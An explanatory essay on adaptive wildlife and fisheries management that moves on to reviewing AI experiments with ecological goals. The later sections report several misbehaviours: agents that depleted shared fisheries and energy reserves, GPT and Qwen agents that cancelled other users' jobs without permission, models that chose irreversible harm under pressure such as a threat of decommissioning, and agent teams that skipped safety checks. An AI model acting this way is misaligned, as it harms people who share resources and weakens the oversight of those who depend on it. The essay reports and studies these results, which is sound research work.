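Take a simplified case with invented numbers and only two models, each starting at 50%. After a liberal season, the additive model predicts 8.0 million mallards and the compensatory model predicts 9.0 million. The survey finds 8.3 million. Suppose that predictions typically miss by about 0.5 million, with errors that follow a bell curve. The relative probability of the count under each model is then exp(−miss² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)):

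- additive: a miss of 0.3 million gives 0.835
- compensatory: a miss of 0.7 million gives 0.375

The additive model's new weight is 0.5 × 0.835 ÷ (0.5 × 0.835 + 0.5 × 0.375), or 69%, and the compensatory model's weight falls to 31%. If the next count favoured the additive model by the same ratio, that model's weight would rise to 83%.

The size of the update depends heavily on the assumed error.

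| Typical error of a prediction | Weight of the additive model after one count |
|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 96% |
| 0.5 million | 69% |
| 1 million | 55% |

The real programme made this mistake. The two additive models started with half the weight between them, and after a single year they had more than 99.9%. Johnson reported in *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) that the programme's technical working group considered the updating procedure inadequate because it left out some random errors. Predicted populations had also been 11% too high on average. The service corrected both problems and revised the models.

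In 2000, the model with additive deaths and strong density dependence had 92% of the weight. By 2005, under the revised models, weak density dependence had 91% of the weight and additive deaths had 58%, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. The two sets of weights are not strictly comparable because the hypotheses had changed. But it would still have been wrong to treat the 92% as a firm finding about ducks.

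Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky describe two other limits. The weights compare the models only with each other, so a poor model can still get a high weight if the others are worse. The service also allows more hunting when ducks and ponds are plentiful, which makes the effect of hunting hard to separate from the effect of a wet year. Varying hunting seasons as an experiment would help, but managers have usually found the loss of hunting unacceptable.

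### What the duck programme has changed

This learning has had little effect on the seasons. Scott Boomer, who coordinates the programme, said on the Ducks Unlimited Podcast that seasons had been liberal for more than twenty years. Hunters took about 10% of adult male mallards a year, although the service had expected them to take 12% to 15% under liberal seasons.

Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky had calculated that this might happen. Given the options and objective at the time, knowing for certain which of the four models was right would have added only about 20,000 mallards a year to a harvest of about 1.6 million. But Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that the weights did make the rule more conservative than it was in the early years.

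The clearer benefit was political. Boomer said the regulatory meetings no longer had the same arguments, and Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, also credit the programme with reducing conflict. These sources are the programme's own staff and designers, but their claim is plausible, because people who disagree about hunting can more easily accept a rule when they have agreed beforehand which counts will change it.

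Managers still have to agree on what the rule should achieve. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, called unresolved value judgements the greatest threat to the programme. The original objective gave less weight to harvest if the mallard population was likely to fall below a conservation target. Managers later removed this condition because it could restrict hunting in years when restrictions would not have brought the population up to the target. In 2003, at the request of the flyway councils, the service also agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When it stopped counting Alaska's birds in this population, it first proposed lowering the threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations showed 70% more closures with that threshold, so it settled on 4.75 million.

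Both changes favoured hunting, and no survey could have shown whether they were right, because they were partly about what people wanted from the ducks. There were reasons for each change, and maximising harvest over the long run still requires a healthy population. Williams and Brown (2018) argue that managers should revisit their objectives and options as well as their models.

The rule now applies to far fewer birds. The mid-continent mallard population has ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million since 1992, and the 2023 count of 6.22 million was at the bottom of that range. The 2026 survey, which covers a somewhat different area, found 5.9 million mallards, 26% below the long-term average. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group whose members include many hunters, still expects liberal seasons in 2027–28 and reports that biologists blame drought and habitat loss for the decline. A steady harvest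 rate of about 10% is unlikely to have caused the decline by itself, but it could slow the recovery.

Northern pintails are a harder case. In 2023 crews counted 2.22 million, and the service's rule for the 2024 season allowed each hunter one a day. In 2024 they counted 1.97 million, but the rule for 2025 allowed three because the service had adopted a new population model. The new model may well be better, but the safety of the higher limit depends on whether managers will lower it again if later counts are low.

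The programme also depends on its survey. The pandemic stopped most of the counting in 2020 and 2021, so the service used predictions in place of counts and could not update the weights. Its estimate for 2021 had a standard error of 1.43 million mallards, compared with 0.21 million for the 2023 count, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. The service has since replaced the four mallard models with one that estimates the effects of hunting and crowding directly from the data.

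In 2026 the government replaced the yearly federal rulemaking with a memorandum, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service will normally issue every three years. Annual decisions on harvest levels will continue, according to the service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026).

### Testing a rule in simulated oceans

Fisheries scientists often can't rely on trial and error, because a population of long-lived fish may take decades to recover from a mistake. They use management strategy evaluation to test a harvest rule in computer simulations before anyone fishes under it.

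The scientists first build many simulated oceans that differ in how fast the fish breed, how many die naturally, how much catch goes unreported, and how closely the data match the real stock. In each ocean, the computer generates imperfect survey data, the rule sets a catch from those data alone, and the simulated fleet removes the fish. This cycle repeats over simulated decades. The scientists include oceans they consider unlikely because a rule that does well only in the likeliest one could fail if their judgment is wrong.

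A hypothetical fish stock shows why this helps. It starts at 1 million tonnes, and whatever remains after fishing grows by 25% each year. One rule sets the catch at 20% of the estimated stock, and the other sets it at 10%. In the second ocean, the survey estimate is always twice the true stock.

| | 20% rule | 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate survey: stock after five years | 1,000,000 t | 1,802,000 t |
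| Accurate survey: total catch | 1,000,000 t | 642,000 t |
| Doubled survey: stock after five years | 237,000 t | 1,000,000 t |
| Doubled survey: total catch | 1,220,000 t | 1,000,000 t |

The 20% rule looks better if the survey is accurate. If it isn't, the fleet really takes 40% of the fish each year and the stock falls by three-quarters. Catches over those five years are still higher than with an accurate survey, so the fleet would have little reason to complain until late in the collapse. The 10% rule avoids this collapse but gives up more than a third of the catch when the survey is accurate. Managers can't use simulation alone to choose between the rules, but it lets them see the drawbacks of each beforehand.

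### Southern bluefin tuna since 2011

Southern bluefin tuna are large, valuable fish that live for decades. In 2011 the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a catch rule that scientists had tested in this way. The Australian Department of Agriculture calls the rule a formal rebuilding strategy. The table shows the stock's breeding capacity as a share of what it would be without fishing.

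| Assessment | Share of unfished level | Yearly catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 5% | 9,449 t (2010–11) |
| 2023 | 23% | 20,647 t (2024–26) |
| 2026 | 28% | 23,647 t (2027–29) |

The 2011 assessment used a slightly different measure, but that difference is much too small to explain the improvement. The change since 2023 is less certain because the latest estimate has a plausible range of 21% to 37%. The target is a 50% chance that the stock exceeds 30% of its unfished level. According to CCSBT, the stock should reach that target by 2028, seven years early.

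The rule was only partly responsible for the recovery. The commission had cut catches before 2011, partly because investigators had found large unreported catches. The rule then restrained increases in catches as the fish recovered. It sets limits for three years at a time and can't change them by more than 3,000 tonnes, which protects fishing companies from sudden cuts and the tuna from sudden increases in fishing.

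It has also survived the loss of important data. The first version relied partly on counts of young tuna from aircraft, and those surveys ended in 2018. Scientists designed and tested a new version, which the commission adopted in 2019. It uses catch rates and two genetic methods. In one, scientists take tissue from two-year-old fish, release them, and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. In the other, they look for parent-offspring pairs among the fish they sample. The fewer pairs they find in a sample of a given size, the more adults there must be.

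Every year, the commission's scientists check for exceptional circumstances, meaning conditions outside the range in which they tested the rule. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), describes rules adopted in advance for identifying such circumstances and deciding how to respond. In 2026 the scientists identified exceptional circumstances because the 2025 catch rate was unusually high. According to CCSBT, they judged the risk to the stock to be low and left the planned increase in place. This was probably sensible, since most other indicators had also improved. But a high catch rate can be misleading, as it was for cod in Canada.

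### The collapse of northern cod

After Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977, its scientists recommended catching roughly a fifth of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador each year. They assessed the stock regularly, and the government used their advice to set catch limits, so in principle the harvest rule responded to monitoring.

The estimates were much too high. Scientists relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high as the stock shrank because crews had better equipment and the remaining cod gathered in dense groups. Research surveys gave a less hopeful picture but varied a lot from year to year. *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire, 1996) concluded that assessment errors had led to catch limits that removed a larger share of the stock than intended.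 The doubled survey in the invented example illustrates the same kind of error.

By 1989 scientists had revised their estimates sharply downwards. Meeting the target would have required a catch limit of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have put many people out of work. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Some scientists also blamed unusually cold water, but heavy fishing had left the stock with little ability to withstand the cold.

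The government lifted the moratorium only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. Better data in the early 1980s would have given the government time to reduce catches gradually. By 1989 it had the better estimate but didn't follow it, so poor data explain only part of the collapse.

### The forecast trap

In *The forecast trap* (2022), the ecologist Carl Boettiger argues that managers can get worse results by choosing the model that forecasts best. In several standard fisheries models, he found that this choice sometimes led to smaller catches or fewer fish.

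An invented example shows how. A stock has stayed near 200,000 tonnes for years. With the stock *s* in thousands of tonnes, its true yearly growth is 0.5*s*(1 − *s*/1,000). Growth is what the fleet can take without shrinking the stock. The manager doesn't know the true formula and has two models:

- Model A: 0.8*s*(1 − *s*/400)
- Model B: 0.3*s*(1 − *s*/1,000)

| | Growth at a stock of 200 | Best stock size | True growth at that size |
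|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80 | 500 | 125 |
| Model A | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| Model B | 48 | 500 | 125 |

Model A forecasts perfectly at the current stock size, and Model B is badly wrong. If the fleet takes 80,000 tonnes, Model A predicts that the stock will stay at 200,000 tonnes, and Model B predicts a fall to 168,000. The survey finds 200,000. Updating by Bayes' rule shifts weight to Model A, and because the current stock size is also the best one under Model A, the manager changes nothing. Each year the evidence for Model A gets stronger, while the fishery catches 80,000 tonnes a year when it could catch 125,000 at a different stock size. Model B is wrong about how fast the stock grows but right about the size at which it grows fastest, and only the second matters for choosing a stock size.

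The manager could find this out by letting the stock rise for a few years, but a manager who follows the best forecaster has no reason to try. Boettiger recommends keeping a broader set of models in use. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky raised a related concern about ducks in 2002, writing that uncertainty about conditions outside past experience might matter more than uncertainty within it. Model A would still be useful for predicting next year's stock, but it would be a poor guide to whether a different stock size would be better.

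### How often managers carry it out

Most attempts at adaptive management do not get as far as the duck programme did. Carl Walters, one of the method's founders, reviewed more than 100 attempts in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007). Most had failed in that nobody ran the planned experiment, and the few that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. He attributed this to too little funding for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead a complicated programme.

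Walters set a high standard by wanting managers to treat policies as deliberate experiments. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, used a looser standard and still found few examples. They identified 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which 61 claimed to put it into practice. These described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. Some agencies may do the work without publishing it, so the true number is probably higher. But many people use the term for plans that don't compare predictions with results.

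A newer review, *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson and colleagues, 2023), adds that laws and institutions often leave managers too little flexibility. A manager who learns that a policy is failing may have no legal way to change it until the next plan, or may need the consent of people who benefit from it.

### Conditions that helped

Nichols, Runge and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive harvest management of North American waterfowl populations*, say the process needs objectives, alternative actions, models that predict the results of those actions, and a monitoring programme. Canada had versions of all four for cod, so the list is incomplete. The duck and tuna programmes also had practical advantages that many environmental projects lack.

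Harvest rules for ducks and tuna apply to populations that people can count or estimate. Mallards are visible from aircraft, and scientists have several independent ways to estimate tuna numbers. A river valley restoration project has no single number of this kind. Relying on counts also narrows attention. For example, the duck rules cover only the species they track, not the rest of the wetland.

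Monitoring results arrive soon enough to inform changes to the harvest rules. A duck season ends in winter, and crews count the birds in spring. Tuna take much longer to mature, but sampling two-year-olds gives several years' warning of a shortage of adults. By contrast, no one surveyed the harm from cane toads in Queensland for forty years.

Someone also has the authority to act on the results and is willing to use it. The Fish and Wildlife Service can shorten a season, and the tuna commission's members have so far accepted the limits their rule produced. Canada's fisheries minister had just as much power over cod in 1989. Agreeing on a rule in advance can make bad news harder to ignore, but it doesn't force anyone to follow the rule.

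Finally, each step is small and mostly reversible. If a liberal season is a mistake, the next one can be shorter, and the surviving ducks will breed. This depends on acting while there are still plenty of animals left. After Canada closed the cod fishery, it took 32 years to reopen it. Some interventions also can't be paused safely. On Macquarie Island, baiting that was stopped partway killed hundreds of birds without eliminating the rabbits.

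## AI systems given ecological goals in experiments

Keeping a place wild increasingly takes human work, such as reseeding plants and killing invasive species, and conservationists have partly automated some of it. Cantrell, Martin and Ellis asked in *Designing Autonomy* (2017) whether deep-learning software, which learns from large amounts of data, could look after a wild area without direct human intervention. The Harvard Graduate School of Design, where Cantrell taught landscape architecture, compared the idea to the automation in self-driving cars. Galaz and Mouazen replied in *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2017), and Cantrell, Martin and Ellis defended their idea in *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (2017).

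The proposal was speculative, and its goal of protecting the autonomy of nonhuman processes would be hard to define precisely. If a native tree starts to decline, a system with that goal could replant it or leave it alone, and either choice could count as protecting that autonomy. Later experiments have mostly used goals that are much easier to score, such as tonnes of fish. None of the experiments below involved a living ecosystem.

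### Reinforcement learning for fishing and conservation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to ecologists through two examples, setting fishing quotas and managing an ecosystem near a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. Carl Boettiger, who co-wrote the paper, later described the forecast trap.

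In the quota problem, the program observes the size of a fish stock and chooses how much to catch. Its reward is the value of the catch. It learns to leave fish in the water because they breed and the fleet can catch their offspring later. The reward does not account for seabirds that eat the fish, other species caught in the nets, or which towns get the work.

*Pretty darn good control* (2023), also from Boettiger's group, applied the method to a more complicated simulated fishery with three variables. The learned rule was more profitable and more sustainable than any rule that removed a fixed share of the fish, although the goal still valued fish only as future catch.

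Silvestro and colleagues used a broader objective in 2022. They trained a program, CAPTAIN, to select areas to protect on a limited budget, and users could choose among several measures of biodiversity. In simulations, it saved more species from extinction than selecting areas at random or by the number of species in them. The broader objective is closer to what conservationists want, though a reward based on extinctions does not measure whether common species remain common.

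All these programs depend on their simulators. If the simulated fish breed faster than real ones, the program will learn to overfish. Fisheries scientists reduce this risk by testing harvest rules in many simulated oceans. The programs also make only one kind of decision, which leaves little room for surprising side effects in the simulation. Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, can take instructions in ordinary words and negotiate with each other. Researchers have used them to study a wider range of failures.

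### Language models sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model fish the same lake. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below five tonnes, the fishery collapses. A run lasts up to 12 months.

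The agents can safely take half the stock each month, or ten tonnes each from a full lake. If each took 12 tonnes a month instead, this small excess would empty the lake within three months. The 40 tonnes left after the first month's catch would grow to 80, and the 20 left after the second would grow to 40, which is less than the 60 they would take in the third.

The team ran each model 15 times, divided among the fishery, a shared pasture and a polluted river, which all followed equivalent equations. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in eight runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven and GPT-4 Turbo with six. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never sustained the resource for the full year, and several used it up in the first month.

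Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53% to 33% when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined, but in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

GovSim tests whether agents can share a resource without using it up, which any ecological manager would need to do. But the lake in its fishing scenario contains only fish, and its river scenario poses the same problem in different words, so an agent with a perfect score has only kept one quantity from collapsing.

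Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved.

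| Fishery at its poorest | Sustainable catch per round | Catch needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarce | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it could be chance. The success rates can't be compared with GovSim's because GovSim's agents did not need to eat. Still, models released years later failed in nearly half the runs without laws, although the lake could easily support everyone.

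The scarce lake could support exactly four agents. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. In the ordinary runs with laws, bills whose preview named the member to be expelled passed only 1.6% of the time. Rehm then replayed a single expulsion law to voters in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named who would be expelled and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Starting the community with 100 units in its treasury raised success under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly without expulsions.

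Under Rehm's measure, a run still counts as a success if the agents expel someone but nobody starves. A person managing a real fishing community would probably want to take the expulsion into account.

### Overdrawing an energy reserve

GovSim's agents might have failed because they were selfish or short-sighted. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. In its experiment, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 played households that had surplus energy during the day, as if from solar panels, and needed energy at night. They drew on a shared energy reserve that refilled like a fish stock, slowly when nearly empty or nearly full and fastest in between. The instructions told each agent to maintain its own electricity service and did not mention preserving the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

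The team kept demand constant and varied how quickly the reserve refilled. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no greater than the fastest possible refill rate, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% greater. In the 20% case, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest refill rate, and by rounds five to seven the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents then had less energy for themselves.

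They could have avoided this by cutting their flexible demand. The team calculated that entirely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. The agents' choices looked more like those of households that cared much less about the future. This suggests that short-sightedness was enough to cause the failure, though it doesn't show how the models arrived at their choices. The experiment also banned communication, which had helped in GovSim.

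*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this concern to a hypothetical case in which agents managing electricity grids draw on the same reservoir. Each agent could meet its own target while together they drain the reservoir. The experimental support for this case comes from GovSim.

### Keeping a quantity near a target

Many ecological goals call for a moderate amount of something, such as water in a wetland or deer in a forest. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models hold a quantity near a target or drift into increasing it without limit. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four simple tasks for 100 steps at a time.

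The first task was to harvest a renewable food supply. GPT-4o mini usually let the stock recover fully and then harvested too little, often repeating a fixed cycle of amounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth. Both models did well at keeping one quantity near its target despite random disturbances.

When they had to balance two quantities, both models sometimes kept increasing one far beyond its target. The table shows one GPT-4o mini run, in which the target for each quantity was 100.

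| Step | Amount added to the second quantity | Distance of the second quantity above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

From step 31, the model repeatedly raised the amount it added by five, with occasional pauses. The first quantity stayed within about ten units of its target throughout this period. In another run, the model managed both quantities well for 41 steps before it started overshooting.

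The last task had no upper target. Each extra unit of the same good was worth less, so the task rewarded balance between the two goods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put everything into the first good, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. An explicit hint about balance helped but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions, or reverting to a tendency to maximise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers gave the models a history of their past actions, which they didn't need for these tasks, mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use it. If copying is the cause, a system given only the current readings and the target might avoid much of the drift.

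The paper gives selected examples and no overall failure rates, and it covers two small models that are now well out of date, so its results don't show that current models behave this way. Its most important finding for ecological work is that failures could appear after dozens of correct steps. A short trial would have missed them, and an agent looking after a forest would have to act sensibly for years.

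### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user of a shared resource their own AI agent with having a single agent, called a coordinator, serve everyone. It tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on 77 scenarios. The shared resources were a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. None was ecological, but in each case, as with a river, one user's gain could reduce what was left for others.

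| Task and measure | Claude Opus 5: separate agents that could communicate | Claude Opus 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Software queue: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with patients' details spread over several calls: success rate | 70% | 85% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

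The causes differed between tasks. In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. In the group booking task, agents often committed to an order before reading a message another agent had already sent.

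At the clinic, Opus 5's agents sometimes failed to book a patient in time when the details came over several calls. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact, so missing information was often not the problem. The agents tended to offer a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Clear instructions about urgent bookings raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

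Other fixes worked only in particular settings. A lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped with the computing budget. Giving one agent control of the checkout did almost nothing for group bookings, but a software check that made agents read their messages first helped. When the researchers repeated Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% honoured the request with this check and 46% without it.

These results are a good reason to use a coordinator where users will accept one. Farmers competing for the same water might not, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead won't always be available. The comparison also measures group performance, so it can't show whether a coordinator would treat each user fairly.

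### Teams that share one goal

Trouble can also arise without competing users. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents working on the same job. Their main experiments compared one agent with a team of nine, all copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

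In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. The task was designed so that the agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the lowest possible average was $1,445.

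Software written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model tested, detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

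Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team kept to its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or fix a danger they found. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points.

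This explanation is plausible but not certain. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour, and its input included how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels. The evidence was also weaker for the news recommender.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and give one programmer responsibility and authority for the safety of the whole system. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A river restoration could fail in the same way if one agent ran the dam, another planted trees and none checked whether fish could still reach their spawning grounds. People made a similar mistake in the tamarisk programme, when nobody was clearly responsible for replanting the areas where flycatchers nested.

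### Models trained to favour nature

A developer might try to prevent ecological harm by training a model to care about living things. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested this approach with a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B. Northen and Wang trained three versions on documents about outcomes that benefit people, the biosphere and AI systems together. They then gave every version written decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another benefited everyone. The prompts applied increasing pressure to choose the harmful option. The table shows how often each version chose that option in 22 scenarios.

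| Pressure in the prompt | Original model | Lightest training | Heaviest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One metric is the only goal | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 23% |
| Maximum | 77% | 5% | 32% |

Training clearly changed the model's answers. Every version still went ahead in all 16 cases where acting was right, such as controlling a crop pest, so training did not make the model refuse everything. The lightly trained version also mostly resisted a prompt telling it to talk about sustainability while making decisions for short-term profit. With that prompt, the original model chose irreversible harm in 91% of scenarios, even without further pressure.

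Northen and Wang interpret the original model's failures as evidence of underlying biases. A simpler explanation is that the model was following instructions, since its failures increased most when the prompt told it to ignore side effects. Training a model not to harm a forest when a reckless operator tells it to could therefore also make it less responsive to legitimate instructions.

The researchers also found, to their surprise, that the most heavily trained version was the least robust of the three. This result is shaky because they ran each test only once, and changing the software library alone shifted the original model's average score by 0.054, while the trained versions differed by only 0.082. The much larger difference between trained and untrained versions is more convincing.

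The researchers also tested 21 publicly available models. Averaged over the pressure levels, their rates of choosing irreversible harm ranged from zero to 93%. The best-scoring group included Claude models, which might have had an advantage because Claude models helped write the scenarios.

Most of these scenarios offered an option that was good for everyone, which real managers often don't have. In a separate test where helping one interest could harm another, the lightly trained version chose irreversible harm in 31% of cases even without pressure, though this was partly due to the mix of scenarios. A good score on one test is also not strong evidence of safety elsewhere. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found no sign that the tests ranked them in a similar order.

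Claims about what a strongly pro-nature agent would do go well beyond these measurements. In an earlier paper, *Bioalignment* (2026), Northen and Wang trained small models to give more favourable estimates of biological solutions to technical problems. They speculate that such a preference might keep autonomous AI systems from destroying living things, but acknowledge that the link between the models' stated estimates and their decisions is unknown.

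Others fear the opposite, that an agent devoted to nature might act against people. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) had older chatbots debate how to stop people exploiting nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The researchers expected that some answers might include limits on population or AI rule over humans. The wording of the question encouraged extreme answers, and the chatbots were only talking. To test this fear, an experiment would have to give an agent a pro-nature goal and real choices that affect people, then record what it did.

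## Writing an open-ended environmental goal for an AI agent

People can now give AI agents long, open-ended jobs and let them plan and carry out the work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, whether it may pass work to others, or who is liable for any harm. An instruction to restore a river valley has the same gaps.

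Researchers have worked out what can happen when an agent pursues an incomplete goal, and have proposed several remedies. Each remedy has a weakness when the ecosystem changes, but a written mandate can combine parts of them.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a goal that names only some of them. The person's utility U rises with every attribute, but so does C, the cost in a limited resource, and a state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0. Once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world until its score on the stated goal is as close as it can get to the highest possible.

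The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't name is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on something the goal does name, and increase its score.

That might be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Choose any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually bring the person down to that level or below, whichever attributes the goal names, if two conditions hold:

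- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Formally, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set.)
- At least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition usually holds when extra amounts of an attribute are worth less and less.

Suppose a river supplies 96 units of water a year to crops, fish and a wetland. Residents value all three, and doubling the water that one of them gets adds one point to its value:

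value to residents = log₂(crops) + log₂(fish) + log₂(wetland)

The agent's goal names only crops and fish, so its score leaves out the last term.

| Crops | Fish | Wetland | Score on the stated goal | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 16 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| 44 | 44 | 8 | 10.9 | 13.9 |
| 47.5 | 47.5 | 1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

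The agent helps residents at first, because the wetland had more water than they would have chosen to give it. By the fourth row, residents are worse off than at the start, although the agent's score is still rising. After that, each halving of the wetland's water leaves residents almost a full point worse off and barely raises the agent's score.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the law guaranteed the wetland 16 units of water, the agent would have to stop at the third row, which is still better than the start. If a unit of water were worth the same wherever it went, draining the wetland would not leave residents worse off overall. The agent would also do no harm if it stopped early, but the theorem does not show when the losses begin.

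For an ecosystem, the most doubtful assumption is that attributes only compete, because one can also depend on another. If young fish grow up in the wetland, a well-informed agent that values the fish will protect the wetland too. China's campaign against sparrows failed because it overlooked this kind of dependence. The birds it killed also protected the grain.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that make a similar criticism. One reviewer wrote that the assumptions that attributes always increase utility and cost were "doing a lot of work", and that most of the theorems restated simple intuitions. This is fair, but the model does show which facts about a valley matter. Another reviewer objected that no AI system could carry out general tasks, which is no longer a good objection.

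### How far an agent can safely push a proxy

Other researchers have studied the same problem without assuming a shared resource. They start from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines what happens to the real goal as one selects for higher values of the proxy used to measure it. The proxy may stay informative throughout, or it may stop being informative while the goal either keeps improving or stops improving. In the "strong" case, increasing the proxy further makes the goal worse, as in the lower rows of the river table.

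Which case applies depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect if the gap follows a normal distribution, where extreme errors are very rare. If extreme errors are more common, the strong case can occur.

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers can't find the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimization. They judge the strong case to be plausibly the default but don't prove it. Their point about the breaking point applies to the river. Readers can easily find the best allocation in the table only because the table includes the wetland's value, which the agency never wrote down.

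### Penalties for side effects

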